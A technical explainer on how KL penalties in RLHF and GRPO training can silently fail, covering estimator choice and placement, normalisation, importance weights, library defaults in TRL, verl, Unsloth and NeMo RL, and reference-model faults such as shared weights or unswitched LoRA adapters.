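A token-level loss, such as k2 computed separately for each token, uses only ℓ_t, so it gives the opening token a coefficient of 0.1 and leaves out the 3 nats. It discourages unusual tokens but not an ordinary token that leads somewhere unusual. Putting KL in the reward avoids this problem if the software credits each token with the penalties that follow it. PPO's return does this when later rewards are not discounted, and RLOO does it when it sums the penalty over the completion.

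The proof by Liu and colleagues treats a whole completion as a single action, so their equivalence holds exactly if the software adds the tokens' log-ratios before squaring. If it squares each log-ratio first and then adds, the gradient is correct for each next-token choice but not for the whole sequence.

Token-level k3 is further from the target. It applies the forward KL to next-token distributions, but the preceding text is sampled from the policy, whereas a true forward KL would sample it from the reference. Tang and Munos point out that the result is not the gradient of any divergence between whole sequences, or even part of one.

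One experiment tested how much the choice of gradient estimator matters when a policy starts far from its reference. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL, with no other reward. The correct token-level gradient reduced the KL steadily, while token-level k3 made little progress. The full sequence gradient did better than either, especially when noise was reduced by adding a baseline or removing the irrelevant earlier log-ratios.

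### What happened in training runs

Tang and Munos also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH dataset of competition problems, starting from the reference as RLHF does. They plotted reward against KL so that runs could be compared at equal distance from the reference. With k1 in the loss, the model had the highest KL for a given reward at every β, as it would without a penalty. Across values of β, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave nearly the same curve. They suggest this may be because the forward and reverse KL are almost equal when both are small.

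Liu and colleagues tested k1 in the loss directly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen math model with 8 responses per prompt and β = 0.5, ten times the value that open-instruct uses. The training curves were nearly indistinguishable from those of a run without a penalty. A working penalty of that size would have been obvious, because k2 and k3 in the loss both held the reward down at the same β. The k2 run stayed closer to the reference policy than the k3 run and had steadier rewards.

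Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They tested k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH problems. They used RLOO with five answers per problem and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

- With k1 in the reward, training was stable.
- With k3 in the loss, it was also stable, but the finished models scored lower.
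- With k1 in the loss, the Llama runs became unstable at every β except 0.1. The Qwen run was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1.
- With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β.

The instability of k1 in the loss and the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the penalty had no visible effect, are both compatible with a gradient that is zero on average but adds noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that the noise caused the failures. At β = 1 with rewards of 0 or 1, no RLOO advantage exceeds 1, so after subtracting β no sampled answer has a positive weight, and the update can only make sampled text less likely. The lack of positive weights can't fully explain the failures, because the Llama run failed at β = 0.05 but stayed stable at 0.1. An inactive penalty is harder to notice in the stable runs, since they give no sign of a fault.

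Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse seen with k3 in the reward to the estimator's high bias and variance. The wrong sign in the yes-or-no example suggests, more specifically, that the collapse occurs because the penalty rewards the policy for moving probability away from tokens the reference preferred, and that a larger β makes this worse.

They then compared the two stable versions on math problems like those in training and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model trained with k1 in the reward scored 6.2% higher on math and 19.1% higher on science than the one with k3 in the loss (both relative improvements). For Llama, the advantage was 15.9% on math and 3.7% on science. In a separate test at β = 0.1, k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat k3 in the loss alone, as the theory predicts.

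The same β can restrain a policy by different amounts under the two methods, so these differences don't show that a correct gradient makes a better model at the same distance from the reference. In these experiments a larger β lowered performance, and the k3 models ended with a smaller forward KL from the reference, so some of k1's advantage may come from a looser restraint. Shah and colleagues measured the forward KL and the entropy to find out why k1 did better, and concluded that neither explains it. Tang and Munos found almost no difference at equal KL, although only while the policy stayed close to the reference.

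The evidence against k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward is much stronger, because the derivation and the experiments agree. A GRPO run with k3 in the loss has a working penalty, though a different one from the reverse KL in the objective, while a run with k1 in the loss has no penalty. Tang and Munos name TRL and open-instruct among the projects whose code differentiated a KL estimate directly. A single setting often selects the formula, and the next section covers these settings.

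### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Later steps can change the penalty's strength even when the right estimator is in the right place. When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it normally rescales only the task reward, because the KL term is in the loss. If a developer moves the penalty into the reward, GRPO normalises both together.

Suppose all four completions of a prompt are correct, so each earns a reward of 1, and their summed log-ratios are 1, 2, 3 and 6 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalised rewards are 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.994. Subtracting the mean removes the task reward and leaves 0.002, 0.001, 0 and −0.003. Dividing by their standard deviation of 0.00187 gives advantages of 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60.

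At β = 0.1, every deviation is a hundred times as large, and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same. In symbols, for a group with equal task rewards,

advantage = −β · (k − mean of k) / (β · standard deviation of k)

and β cancels. However small the coefficient, the penalty produces advantages as large as those of a normal reward. The only exception is when the software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and β is so small that this constant dominates.

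This has the opposite effect to an inactive penalty. As a policy improves, it answers more prompts correctly in every sample, and for those prompts the KL term alone determines the update, which is still full size. A developer who set β to 0.001 to keep the penalty negligible may see progress stop, and reducing β further won't help. When task rewards differ within a group, β still controls the size of the penalty relative to the reward, because both are divided by the same number.

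When the penalty is in the loss, normalising the rewards also changes the balance between reward and penalty. If one of 16 completions is correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.24, so dividing by it multiplies the reward's part of the update by about 4. If eight are correct, the factor is 2. Normalisation doesn't change the penalty, so the same β is about half as strong, relative to the reward, on the harder prompt.

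The formulas Liu and colleagues list for common algorithms suggest two ways to avoid this. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so β can't cancel. PPO and some versions of REINFORCE normalise over the whole batch, where the task rewards are unlikely to all be the same.

When the penalty is in the reward, subtracting the mean can also cancel it. If a policy writes the same completion every time, all the samples have the same penalty and every advantage is zero. The penalty then has no effect on the policy, even if the logged KL is 50 nats, because the samples include no other completion to make more likely.

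### Samples from an older policy

All the gradients so far assume that the current policy generated the samples. When an older rollout policy generated them, each sample needs an importance weight, π / π_old, the ratio PPO uses.

Suppose that in the yes-or-no example the rollout policy gave "yes" a probability of 0.6, while the current policy gives it 0.8. The old samples then contain too many "no" tokens, and the unweighted average of k1 is 0.6 × 0.47 − 0.4 × 0.92, or −0.08, although a KL divergence can't be negative. Weighting the "yes" samples by 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and the "no" samples by 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 restores the average to 0.193.

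When the penalty is in the reward, PPO applies this correction automatically, because it multiplies the whole advantage by the same ratio, which it also clips. When the penalty is in the loss, the software has to apply the weights separately. Liu and colleagues report that implementations commonly omit this step. In the example, omitting the weights changes the gradient of k2 in the loss from 0.222 to 0.350, which has the right sign but is too large. In other cases the gradient could be too small.

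The missing weights are more harmful when k1 is in the loss, because its gradient is no longer zero on average. In the example the average is −0.20, which pushes the policy further towards "yes" and away from both the reference and the rollout policy. The push grows as the policies separate, so the error reinforces itself.

Weighting by π / π_old can also correct the gradient of k1 in the loss if the software differentiates through the weight. The derivative of (π / π_old) · ℓ is (π / π_old) · (ℓ + 1) · ∇log π, and the term from the 1 averages to zero, which leaves the correct gradient. This works even on fresh samples, where every weight equals 1, because the weight's derivative still supplies the ℓ · ∇log π term. The same correction works for k3. If the code treats the weight as a constant, the gradient of k1 again averages to zero. Both versions of the code log the same penalty value,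 so a reviewer can't tell from that value alone whether the gradient is correct.

A whole completion's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, which makes it extremely noisy. If each of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Developers therefore usually weight each token separately, which is more stable but no longer gives the exact gradient for the sequence. Shah and colleagues note that all four of their configurations are biased on stale samples.

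There is an exception when the software squares the log-ratio of the whole completion and subtracts a suitable baseline. At the optimal policy, as the second section explained, the reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every completion of a prompt, so every coefficient is zero, whichever policy wrote the samples. Tang and Munos single out the squared penalty for training on old data because it preserves the optimum, even though it changes the path towards it.

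Shah and colleagues tested all four configurations in asynchronous training, where generation and learning run in parallel. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. The level is roughly how many updates the samples can lag behind. Runs without a penalty became unstable, but k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept training stable with β at only 0.005. Training was unstable with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. The same pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a level of 10, and k1 in the reward again produced a better final model than k3 in the loss.

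This supports keeping the penalty more strongly than their on-policy results do. On a code-reasoning task with fresh samples, the run without a penalty did best. With old samples, a small penalty prevented failures, although the reference was the starting model rather than the rollout policy. The penalty may have worked by slowing the policy's overall movement, which also limits how outdated the samples become.

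An error in the importance weights can be hard to notice. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes one in TRL's GRPO code, which pull request 6594 addressed. According to Bajaj, the KL correction should have used a separate weight for each token, but a single line replaced these with an average over the sequence. The training loss kept falling and the evaluation metrics seemed to improve. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with DeepSeek-V3's specification. This account is secondhand, and the code change itself would be better evidence of which ratio was wrong.

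Averaging the weights this way could remove most of the correction. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the average is 1, so the software would treat all three as fresh samples. Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have revealed the error without an outside specification to compare against. A check before training could have revealed it, because a developer can derive the exact gradient of the KL from its definition for a vocabulary of two or three tokens and compare it with the code's output.

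## Settings and code changes that switch the penalty off

Even correct code for the KL gradient has no effect if the configuration disables it. Open-source training libraries control the penalty through a few settings whose names, defaults and meanings differ between libraries, and some leave it off by default. Training without the penalty is a legitimate choice, so the software normally raises no error, and a developer who assumes the penalty is on may not notice during the whole run that it is off.

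### What the libraries do by default

Hugging Face's TRL library has a separate trainer for each algorithm, and its *GRPO Trainer* and *RLOO Trainer* pages document two of them. Unsloth wraps TRL, and its *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* lists its settings. Two other libraries, verl and NVIDIA's NeMo RL, have their own trainers, described in verl's *Config Explanation* and NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*.

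| Library and trainer | Coefficient | Default | Placement | Result at the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, GRPO (0.22.1 and 1.x) | `beta` | 0.0 | k3 in the loss | No penalty and no reference model |
| TRL, RLOO (1.9.0) | `beta` | 0.05 | k1 in the reward | Penalty on |
| Unsloth, GRPO | `beta` | 0.0 | Loss | No penalty and no reference model |
| verl (October 2026) | `kl_loss_coef` | 0.001 | k3 in the loss | No penalty in the loss, because `use_kl_loss` is False |
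| NeMo RL, GRPO | `reference_policy_kl_penalty` | Depends on the configuration file | k3 in the loss | Depends on the file |

TRL's defaults probably affect the most people. Hugging Face's release announcement *TRL v1.0* (2026) reported about 3 million TRL downloads a month, compared with about 100,000 for verl.

### How TRL's GRPO default became zero

In TRL's GRPO trainer, `beta` is the coefficient of the KL penalty. At its default of 0.0, TRL omits the KL term from the loss and does not load a reference model. Hugging Face justifies this default by citing Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, the recipes that made training without the penalty popular.

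Those recipes were for tasks with checkable answers, but the default applies to every reward. A developer who supplies a learned reward model without setting `beta` gets no penalty, even though the evidence for using a penalty is strongest with learned reward models.

TRL's GRPO documentation makes it easy to miss that the penalty is off by default. It introduces GRPO as a method that keeps the model close to the reference policy, but its first example script doesn't set `beta`, so anyone who copies the script trains without the penalty. The explanation of the default comes after the formulas. The page also describes clipping as a limit on how far updates move from the "reference policy", although the formula beside it uses the rollout policy. By default, TRL takes one gradient step per batch, so clipping has no effect either.

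In early 2025, TRL's maintainers were not yet convinced that training without the penalty worked. A contributor with the username ingambe (2025) proposed that TRL skip loading the reference model when `beta` is zero. Quentin Gallouédec, who had contributed the GRPO trainer, asked for any reference suggesting that training without the KL term could give good results. The contributor responded by running the documentation's example, which rewarded completions for being close to 20 characters long, with `beta=0`. TRL merged the change on 18 February 2025.

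In the March 2025 edition of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, `beta` could be set to zero but defaulted to 0.04. In the edition for version 0.22.1, the default is 0.0. A script that doesn't set `beta` therefore trains with a KL penalty under the older version but not under the newer one.

Comparing the reward curves from the two versions would not reliably reveal the missing penalty, because other defaults changed too and could also explain a difference. The sampling temperature rose from 0.9 to 1.0, and the loss began to average over all tokens in the batch instead of averaging within each completion first.

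A user on Hugging Face's forum asked why the GRPO loss was always zero. A reply in the thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, multiplied the final logged KL of 0.00055 by the old default coefficient of 0.04. The product, 0.000022, almost exactly matched the reported loss.

The two numbers agree because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group. With one gradient step per batch and every completion weighted equally, the reward part of the loss is zero, though its gradient is not. Only the KL term remains, so the loss is zero at `beta=0`. With the newer averaging, longer completions count for more and the advantages no longer cancel, so a small nonzero loss in a current run isn't evidence that the penalty is on.

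### The same name in a different trainer

TRL's RLOO trainer also calls its coefficient `beta`, but the default is 0.05. At that value, a completion with a summed log-ratio of 20 nats loses 1 point, the usual reward for a correct answer. TRL does not backpropagate through this KL estimate, which is correct when k1 is in the reward.

According to Hugging Face, large parts of the RLOO and GRPO trainers match almost line for line. This makes it easy to convert a script from one trainer to the other by changing the class names. If the script leaves `beta` unset, switching from RLOO to GRPO removes the penalty, and switching back restores it. Comparing the two algorithms at their default settings therefore partly compares training with and without the penalty.

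Copying `beta=0.05` into the GRPO script would turn the penalty on, but it would not reproduce the RLOO run, because the two differ in which KL estimator they use, where they apply it and how they scale the reward.

### A coefficient without its switch

In verl, the coefficient and the switch are separate settings. This configuration looks as if it includes a penalty:

```yaml
algorithm:
  use_kl_in_reward: False
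actor_rollout_ref:
  actor:
    use_kl_loss: False
    kl_loss_coef: 0.001
    kl_loss_type: low_var_kl
  ref:
    log_prob_micro_batch_size_per_gpu: 16
```

verl enables the reference model only if `use_kl_loss` or `use_kl_in_reward` is True. If both are False, the config can still contain a positive KL coefficient, a formula for the KL, and settings for the reference model, but verl ignores the coefficient, and raising it from 0.001 to 10 would change nothing.

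The correction is one line:

```yaml
actor_rollout_ref:
  actor:
    use_kl_loss: True
    kl_loss_coef: 0.001
    kl_loss_type: low_var_kl
```

Now verl enables the reference model and adds the k3 estimate to the loss. Whether a KL coefficient of 0.001 is large enough depends on the reward.

The default file has the comment "True for GRPO" next to `use_kl_loss: False`, so a developer who wants standard GRPO has to change the value by hand. Turning on `use_kl_in_reward` instead would also enable the reference model, but `kl_loss_coef` would still have no effect because it multiplies only the term in the loss. This fault comes from how verl documents its settings, not from a bug in verl. It would be easy to miss in code review because the most visible line, the coefficient, is correct.

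A command-line override can also set the wrong key. The full name of the switch in verl is `actor_rollout_ref.actor.use_kl_loss`. If a developer types `actor.use_kl_loss=True` instead, Hydra, verl's configuration tool, normally rejects it because that key doesn't exist. If the developer then adds a plus sign in front, Hydra creates a new entry under the shorter name. The run starts, but the trainer reads the original key, which is still `False`.

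### A formula that doesn't suit its placement

Even with `use_kl_loss` set to True, the penalty does not work as intended under one value of `kl_loss_type`. The table lists the options that use only the sampled tokens and the gradient each would produce in the yes-or-no example from the previous section. In that example, the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the reference gives it 0.5, and the exact gradient of the reverse KL is 0.222.

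| `kl_loss_type` | What verl adds to the loss | Gradient on fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| `kl` | k1 | 0 |
| `abs` | Absolute value of the log-ratio | 0.320 |
| `mse` | k2 | 0.222 |
| `low_var_kl` | k3 | 0.300 |
| `k1+` or `k3+` | Value of k1 or k3, with the gradient of k2 | 0.222 |

The option with the most obvious name, `kl`, is inactive in the loss because it uses k1, whose gradient averages to zero. A developer could easily choose it when moving a penalty from the reward to the loss, because k1 is the correct estimator in the reward and keeping the same formula seems cautious.

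`kl` can be worse than inactive on samples from an earlier policy, as the previous section explained. The example settings in verl's documentation produce such samples. With 1,024 prompts per batch and mini-batches of 256, each batch gives four gradient steps, and only the first uses samples from the current policy.

The `abs` option restrains the policy but does not penalise the KL. Its average gradient on fresh samples is that of Σ |π − π_ref|, twice the total variation distance. This restraint is strong near the reference and weak far from it. If the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.51, the gradient is 0.50, compared with 0.01 for the reverse KL. At 0.999, it is 0.002, compared with 0.007.

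The options ending in a plus sign solve the problem by logging the value of one estimator and using the gradient of k2. A developer can then have both an unbiased KL estimate in the logs and a correct gradient for each next-token choice.

A personal blog post, *The critical implementation detail of KL loss in GRPO*, correctly warns that developers cannot simply move a KL penalty from the reward to the loss, especially when the samples come from an older policy. With an importance weight on each token, k2 needs only the sampled tokens to give the same next-token gradient, on average, as the KL over the whole vocabulary. The full-vocabulary computation that the post says is required is therefore unnecessary.

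### Wrappers that change or lose a setting

Many developers use TRL through another package. Hugging Face says Unsloth and Axolotl, which together have thousands of users, are built directly on TRL's trainers. Each layer between the developer's configuration file and the trainer can change the KL coefficient.

When a user selected DAPO, Unsloth used to set `beta` to zero even if the user had chosen a positive value. This followed the published recipe, but a user might want DAPO's other features together with a penalty. *Do not force set beta to 0 for DAPO* (Datta0, 2025) removed the override in response to Unsloth issue 3596, and Unsloth merged the change on 17 November 2025.

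The sample output in the pull request is from a run with `beta` set to 0.7. Unsloth now keeps that value and warns that the DAPO paper recommends zero. To match the paper, it still excludes truncated completions from the loss and raises the upper clipping limit to 0.28. The warning appears when the penalty is on, so a user who forgot to set `beta` gets the default of zero and has no reason to expect a warning.

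The old override may have affected some users who did not deliberately choose DAPO. In TRL 0.22.1, `loss_type` defaults to `"dapo"`, which selects only the averaging method and does not change `beta`. A wrapper that passed on this default and then treated it as a request for the whole DAPO recipe would have removed the penalty from ordinary GRPO runs. This is an inference from TRL's default and is not stated in the pull request.

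Wrappers can also drop a setting altogether. Suppose a wrapper copies the user's settings into TRL's GRPO configuration one by one, and its developers forgot `beta`. A user who asked for 0.1 would get TRL's default instead, which was 0.04 in the March 2025 version but is zero in version 0.22.1. Upgrading TRL from the first version to the second would switch off the weakened penalty without any change to the wrapper's code.

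Renamed settings create a similar risk. In version 0.22.0, Hugging Face renamed the coefficient in TRL's RLOO trainer from `kl_coef` to `beta`. A script that passes the old name directly to the new configuration class should fail with an error. But if a wrapper discards names the class does not recognise, RLOO would use the default of 0.05 without warning, and the penalty would remain on at a strength the user had not chosen.

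The same release removed `token_level_kl`, and the trainer now computes the KL only for the whole completion. Older scripts may also rely on TRL's adaptive controller, which Lambert traces to version 0.11.4. A developer who moves such a script to a current version has to choose a fixed coefficient.

TRL's users now have some protection against changes like these. Version 1.0, released on 31 March 2026, introduced semantic versioning for the stable trainers, which include GRPO and RLOO, so a change that breaks existing code requires a new major version. The announcement lists shifted defaults among the changes that had caused trouble for other projects. Versioning doesn't help someone who runs a script from early 2025 on a current version, or whose wrapper changes its own defaults. Setting `beta` explicitly in every script, even when the intended value is the default, protects against a changed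 default but not against a wrapper that overrides or drops the setting.

### Recipes copied in part

Copying only some settings from a published recipe can remove a restraint, because the settings work together. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes a GRPO configuration with settings from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It uses 16 completions per prompt, `beta=0.001` and `epsilon=10`, where `epsilon` is the clipping limit and is normally 0.2.

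At `epsilon=10`, a token with a positive advantage can become 11 times as likely before clipping stops its gradient. A token with a negative advantage never reaches the lower limit, because that limit is −9 and a probability ratio cannot be negative. Clipping is therefore almost off, and the KL term is the main restraint left in the loss. A developer who copies `epsilon=10` into a script but leaves `beta` at TRL's default trains with almost no clipping and no KL penalty.

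The same documentation sets `beta=0.0` in its configuration for GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes PPO's ratio for the whole completion. A developer who starts from that configuration and later replaces the math checker with a reward model needs to reconsider the `beta` setting. The software doesn't link `beta` to the choice of reward, and the reward would probably keep rising after the change.

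A recipe can also lose its penalty when a developer moves it to another library. A coefficient of 0.001 is enough to turn the penalty on in TRL, but verl also needs `use_kl_loss`. Other libraries, such as OpenRLHF and SkyRL, have their own settings, so the developer needs to carry over more than the coefficient's value.

### Combinations that the software can reject

Software can catch some of these mistakes before training starts. In NeMo RL, the `token_level_loss` setting determines whether the loss averages over all tokens or first within each completion. GSPO requires the second method. If a developer combines GSPO with the first, the program stops with an error. NVIDIA says this is better than "training with a silently different objective".

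These checks work because the combinations are never valid. A penalty of zero is often valid, so a library can't refuse every run that lacks a penalty. It could refuse a positive coefficient whose switch is off, or k1 in the loss without the correction that makes its gradient right, since a developer would rarely want either. Hugging Face plans to have TRL print warnings during training, and its announcement gives three examples, none of which is a missing KL penalty: unused GPU memory, rewards that hardly vary within a group, and too much clipping.

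In NeMo RL, a setting can also appear to change the penalty's strength when it hasn't. The choice of averaging applies to both the KL term and the reward term. Suppose one completion has 10 tokens and an average KL estimate of 0.1 per token, while another has 1,000 tokens and an average of 0.01. Averaging over all tokens gives 11/1,010, or about 0.011. Averaging within each completion first gives 0.055, about five times as much.

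The logged penalty would therefore jump fivefold after the switch, although the balance between reward and penalty would stay the same for every token. The run may still turn out differently, because the switch changes how much each completion counts in the update.

Another NeMo RL setting, `use_on_policy_kl_approximation`, affects the penalty on older samples. It is False by default, so the software doesn't reweight the KL term when the policy has moved since the batch was sampled. Setting it to True adds the importance weights. As the previous section explained, which divergence the gradient reduces depends on whether the software differentiates through those weights, and the formula in NVIDIA's guide doesn't show whether it does.

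### The sign error of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues (2019) also described a bug that reversed the reward but left the penalty working. When they reorganised their code, they flipped the sign of the reward. They wrote that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty.

The paper doesn't show the faulty line, and its description is puzzling at first. Reversing the sign of a penalty should turn it into a bonus for moving away from the reference, which would make the text less coherent. The likely explanation is that the first flip applied to the whole penalised reward. The intended quantity was

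r − β · log-ratio

Negating all of it gives −r + β · log-ratio, which rewards the policy for writing text the reference would almost never produce. Flipping the KL term a second time gives

−r − β · log-ratio

Training now pushes the policy toward the lowest reward, while the penalty still holds it near the reference. In the three-answer example from the second section, at β = 1, the best policy would give the bare answer, which has the lowest reward, a probability of 0.88. The probability of the fully worked solution would fall from 0.05 under the reference to less than 0.01.

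People rated the model's continuations during training to teach it to continue text with a positive tone. With the sign reversed, the model learned to write negative text in natural language. The labellers' instructions were also to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. Those ratings now acted as the highest rewards, so the labellers reinforced explicit text each time they followed the instructions, and the model soon wrote nothing else.

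The researchers were asleep during the run, so nobody stopped it, and they discovered the problem only after training had finished. The labellers could see what the model was writing but had no way to halt training. The paper suggests giving them one, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

The penalty made this bug harder to recognise because it kept the text fluent. Without a working penalty, the reversed reward would probably have produced gibberish, which most people would recognise as a fault. A check of only the distance from the reference could have passed this run, since the KL term was working and the mistake was in the reward.

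## Faults in the reference model and in the probabilities compared

In the 2019 run, the penalty measured the right distance but the reward was wrong. A run can also have the right reward, a positive β and an active penalty, but measure the wrong distance because the software compares the policy with the wrong model or compares mismatched probabilities. The configuration file then looks correct, so to find the fault a developer has to read the code that loads the reference and scores the samples.

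### When the reference is the policy

In Python, assigning a model to a second variable does not copy it:

```python
ref_model = policy                  # a second name for the same weights
ref_model = copy.deepcopy(policy)   # a separate copy
```

With the first line, every gradient step that changes the policy also changes the reference. The reference pass therefore returns the current policy's log-probabilities, so every log-ratio is zero, and so are k1, k2 and k3. The penalty's gradient is also zero if k1 is in the reward, or if k2 or k3 is in the loss, so a β of 10 has the same effect as a β of 0.

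The logged KL can still be slightly positive if the trainer computes the reference log-probabilities once per batch and then takes several gradient steps, because the policy moves away from the stored values after the first step. The KL returns to zero with each new batch. It measures the distance from the policy at the start of the batch, so penalising it doesn't prevent slow drift any better than PPO's clipping does.

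If the policy and the reference are the same model object, marking the reference's weights as untrainable would also freeze the policy, and the developer would soon notice that nothing was learning. If the code only turns off gradient tracking during the reference pass, the policy still trains, so the developer doesn't see that sign of the fault.

The same fault can occur with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each large weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. Switching off the adapter recovers the original model, so the trainer doesn't need a second copy in memory. If the adapter stays on during the reference pass, the trainer compares the policy with itself.

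PyTorch's *disable_adapter* documents how its torchtune library turns adapters off for the reference pass. The function checks every module for a callable `adapter_params` and a `disabled` flag. If a module has both, the function sets the flag to True and resets it after the pass. A custom adapter that lacks either attribute therefore stays on. A layer trained directly, without an adapter, also keeps its trained weights because it has no adapter to turn off. In both cases the reference shares some of the policy's trained weights, so the KL is positive but too small.

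The call that disables adapters also differs between libraries and versions. A helper function in *Source code for maxent_grpo.training.trl_trainer* disables them "when the model exposes a supported API". If such a helper does nothing when it finds no supported call, upgrading a library could leave the adapter on without raising an error.

LoRA normally initializes its B matrix to zero, so the adapter has no effect at first, and the log-ratios are zero whether the adapter is on or off during the reference pass. A correct run and a faulty one therefore look the same on the first step and differ only after the policy has changed.

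### When the reference is a different model

Developers often use one LoRA adapter for supervised fine-tuning and then continue training it with reinforcement learning:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("base-model")
model = PeftModel.from_pretrained(model, "sft-adapter", is_trainable=True)
trainer = GRPOTrainer(model=model, args=GRPOConfig(beta=0.05), ...)
```

If the trainer gets its reference by switching the adapter off, it also switches off the supervised fine-tuning. The reference is then the base model, and the penalty pulls the policy back towards it.

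Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability that the model uses the requested format from 0.05 to 0.90, but the penalty still uses the base model as its reference. The KL from the base model is then 2.4 nats on that choice alone, before any reinforcement learning. If the reward doesn't depend on the format, the optimal policy uses it only 5% of the time, as the base model does. A larger β makes the damage worse. Because the penalty is active, a test that only checks whether β changes the run would not find the fault.

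One way to avoid this fault is to merge the fine-tuned adapter into the base weights and train a new adapter on top, so that switching off the new adapter gives the supervised model. Another is to load the reference separately, which the Axolotl code change *feat: enable trl's autounwrap* makes optional. By default, when training uses an adapter, Axolotl passes no reference model and relies on TRL to switch the adapter off. If the user sets `rl_adapter_ref_model`, Axolotl loads the model a second time as the reference, which takes more memory. A trainer could also keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned adapter and select it for the reference pass. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* imports a helper called `use_adapter`, whose name suggests this kind of selection, but a developer should check what the installed version does with an adapter that has already been trained.

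Restarting a run can also change the reference. TRL's GRPO trainer has no argument for a reference model, so it has to derive one from `model`. Its code imports functions that appear to read a model's identifier from its configuration and create a model from a path. If TRL uses these functions to build the reference, restarting a crashed run with `model="run/checkpoint-2000"` makes that checkpoint both the starting policy and the reference.

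The `resume_from_checkpoint` argument should be safer. The developer creates the trainer with the original model, and TRL then loads the saved states for the model, the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule. Hugging Face doesn't mention the reference model when describing this process, but a reference built from the original path before training resumes should stay unchanged.

If a run restarts with its current policy as the reference instead of the original one, the logged KL drops to zero and starts to grow again. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the policy is 0.25 nats from the reference when the first stage reaches the optimum. If the run restarts with that policy as the reference and reaches the new optimum, the logged KL is 0.28 nats, but the policy is 1.11 nats from the original reference. As with deliberate resets, four such restarts give five stages and an effective coefficient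 of β/5.

Merging the adapter is the right step between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but repeating it at a restart causes this fault. The merged weights then include the reinforcement learning done so far, so switching off the new adapter gives the checkpoint as the reference instead of the supervised fine-tuned model.

### When the reference moves during the run

TRL can also move the reference on purpose. Three settings control this:

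- `sync_ref_model` turns the synchronisation on. It is False by default.
- `ref_model_sync_steps` is the number of steps between updates, 512 by default.
- `ref_model_mixup_alpha`, or α, is the current policy's share in the new reference, 0.6 by default.

Hugging Face gives the update as

new reference = α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference

and traces it to a method called TR-DPO. Applied to the weights, it leaves the starting model with a share of 0.4 after the first update and 0.4⁵, or about 1%, after the fifth, at step 2,560. A run of fewer than 512 steps never updates the reference. If `sync_ref_model` is False, the other two settings have no effect, so their presence in a configuration file doesn't mean that the reference moves.

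If a weight moves at a constant rate, the reference eventually trails it by about 341 steps just after each update and about 853 just before the next. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it goes. Each update reduces the gap in the weights by 60%. For small gaps, the KL is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so the logged KL falls by about 84% and then climbs until the next update. Because its peaks stop rising, a developer who copied these settings without noticing them might think the run is stable.

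### Scoring the same text in two different ways

Even with the right reference, the software has to score the same tokens under both models in the same way. In Lambert's example code, the policy first generates a completion, and a separate forward pass then computes the log-probabilities. A KL estimate can therefore involve three distributions: S, which produced the samples; P, which supplies the policy's log-probabilities; and R, which supplies the reference's. The average of k1 is

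E_S[ log P − log R ] = KL(S || R) − KL(S || P)

In a correct run S equals P, so the last term is zero and the estimate is the reverse KL. The formula also gives the effect of a software error when the policy and the reference have identical weights. The average is positive if the error affects only the reference's scores and negative if it affects only the policy's scores. An error in the sampling alone leaves P equal to R, so the estimate is zero at first and becomes wrong only as the policy changes.

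| Fault | Average k1 with identical weights | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reference reads a different chat template or lacks an attention mask | Positive | Too high or too low |
| Dropout on for the policy's scores only | Negative | Too low |
| Sampling temperature applied to the policy's scores only | Positive | Too high or too low |
| Sampling temperature applied to the reference's scores only | Negative | Too high or too low |
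| Policy and reference in different numerical precision | Close to zero, either sign | Small error |
| Sampling with top-k or a minimum length | Zero | Can become negative |
| Padding tokens counted in the KL | Zero | Can become negative |

The signs apply only to k1. Since k2 and k3 are never negative, any difference in scoring raises their average above zero, and a trainer that logs k3 will never report a negative KL.

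The reference's input may lack the chat template, the fixed text that marks which parts of a conversation belong to the user and which to the model. Suppose the policy receives a question in the template and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, while the reference receives the bare question and gives the same answer 0.3. The log-ratio is 1.1 even though the two models have identical weights. Training then pulls the policy towards the reference's response to a prompt that users will never send. Leaving the image out of the reference's input in a vision-language run has a similar effect.

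A tokeniser mismatch usually causes a much larger error. If the policy and the reference give the same token different IDs, the reference scores a different, mostly nonsensical text. A subtler mismatch occurs when the software turns the completion back into text and tokenises it again, because the new tokens may split the words differently from the ones the policy sampled.

Padding extends the shorter sequences in a batch so that all have the same length. The attention mask marks the positions the model should ignore, and a separate mask keeps padding out of the loss. Without the attention mask, the reference model treats padding before the prompt as part of the prompt, so its scores depend on which other sequences are in the batch.

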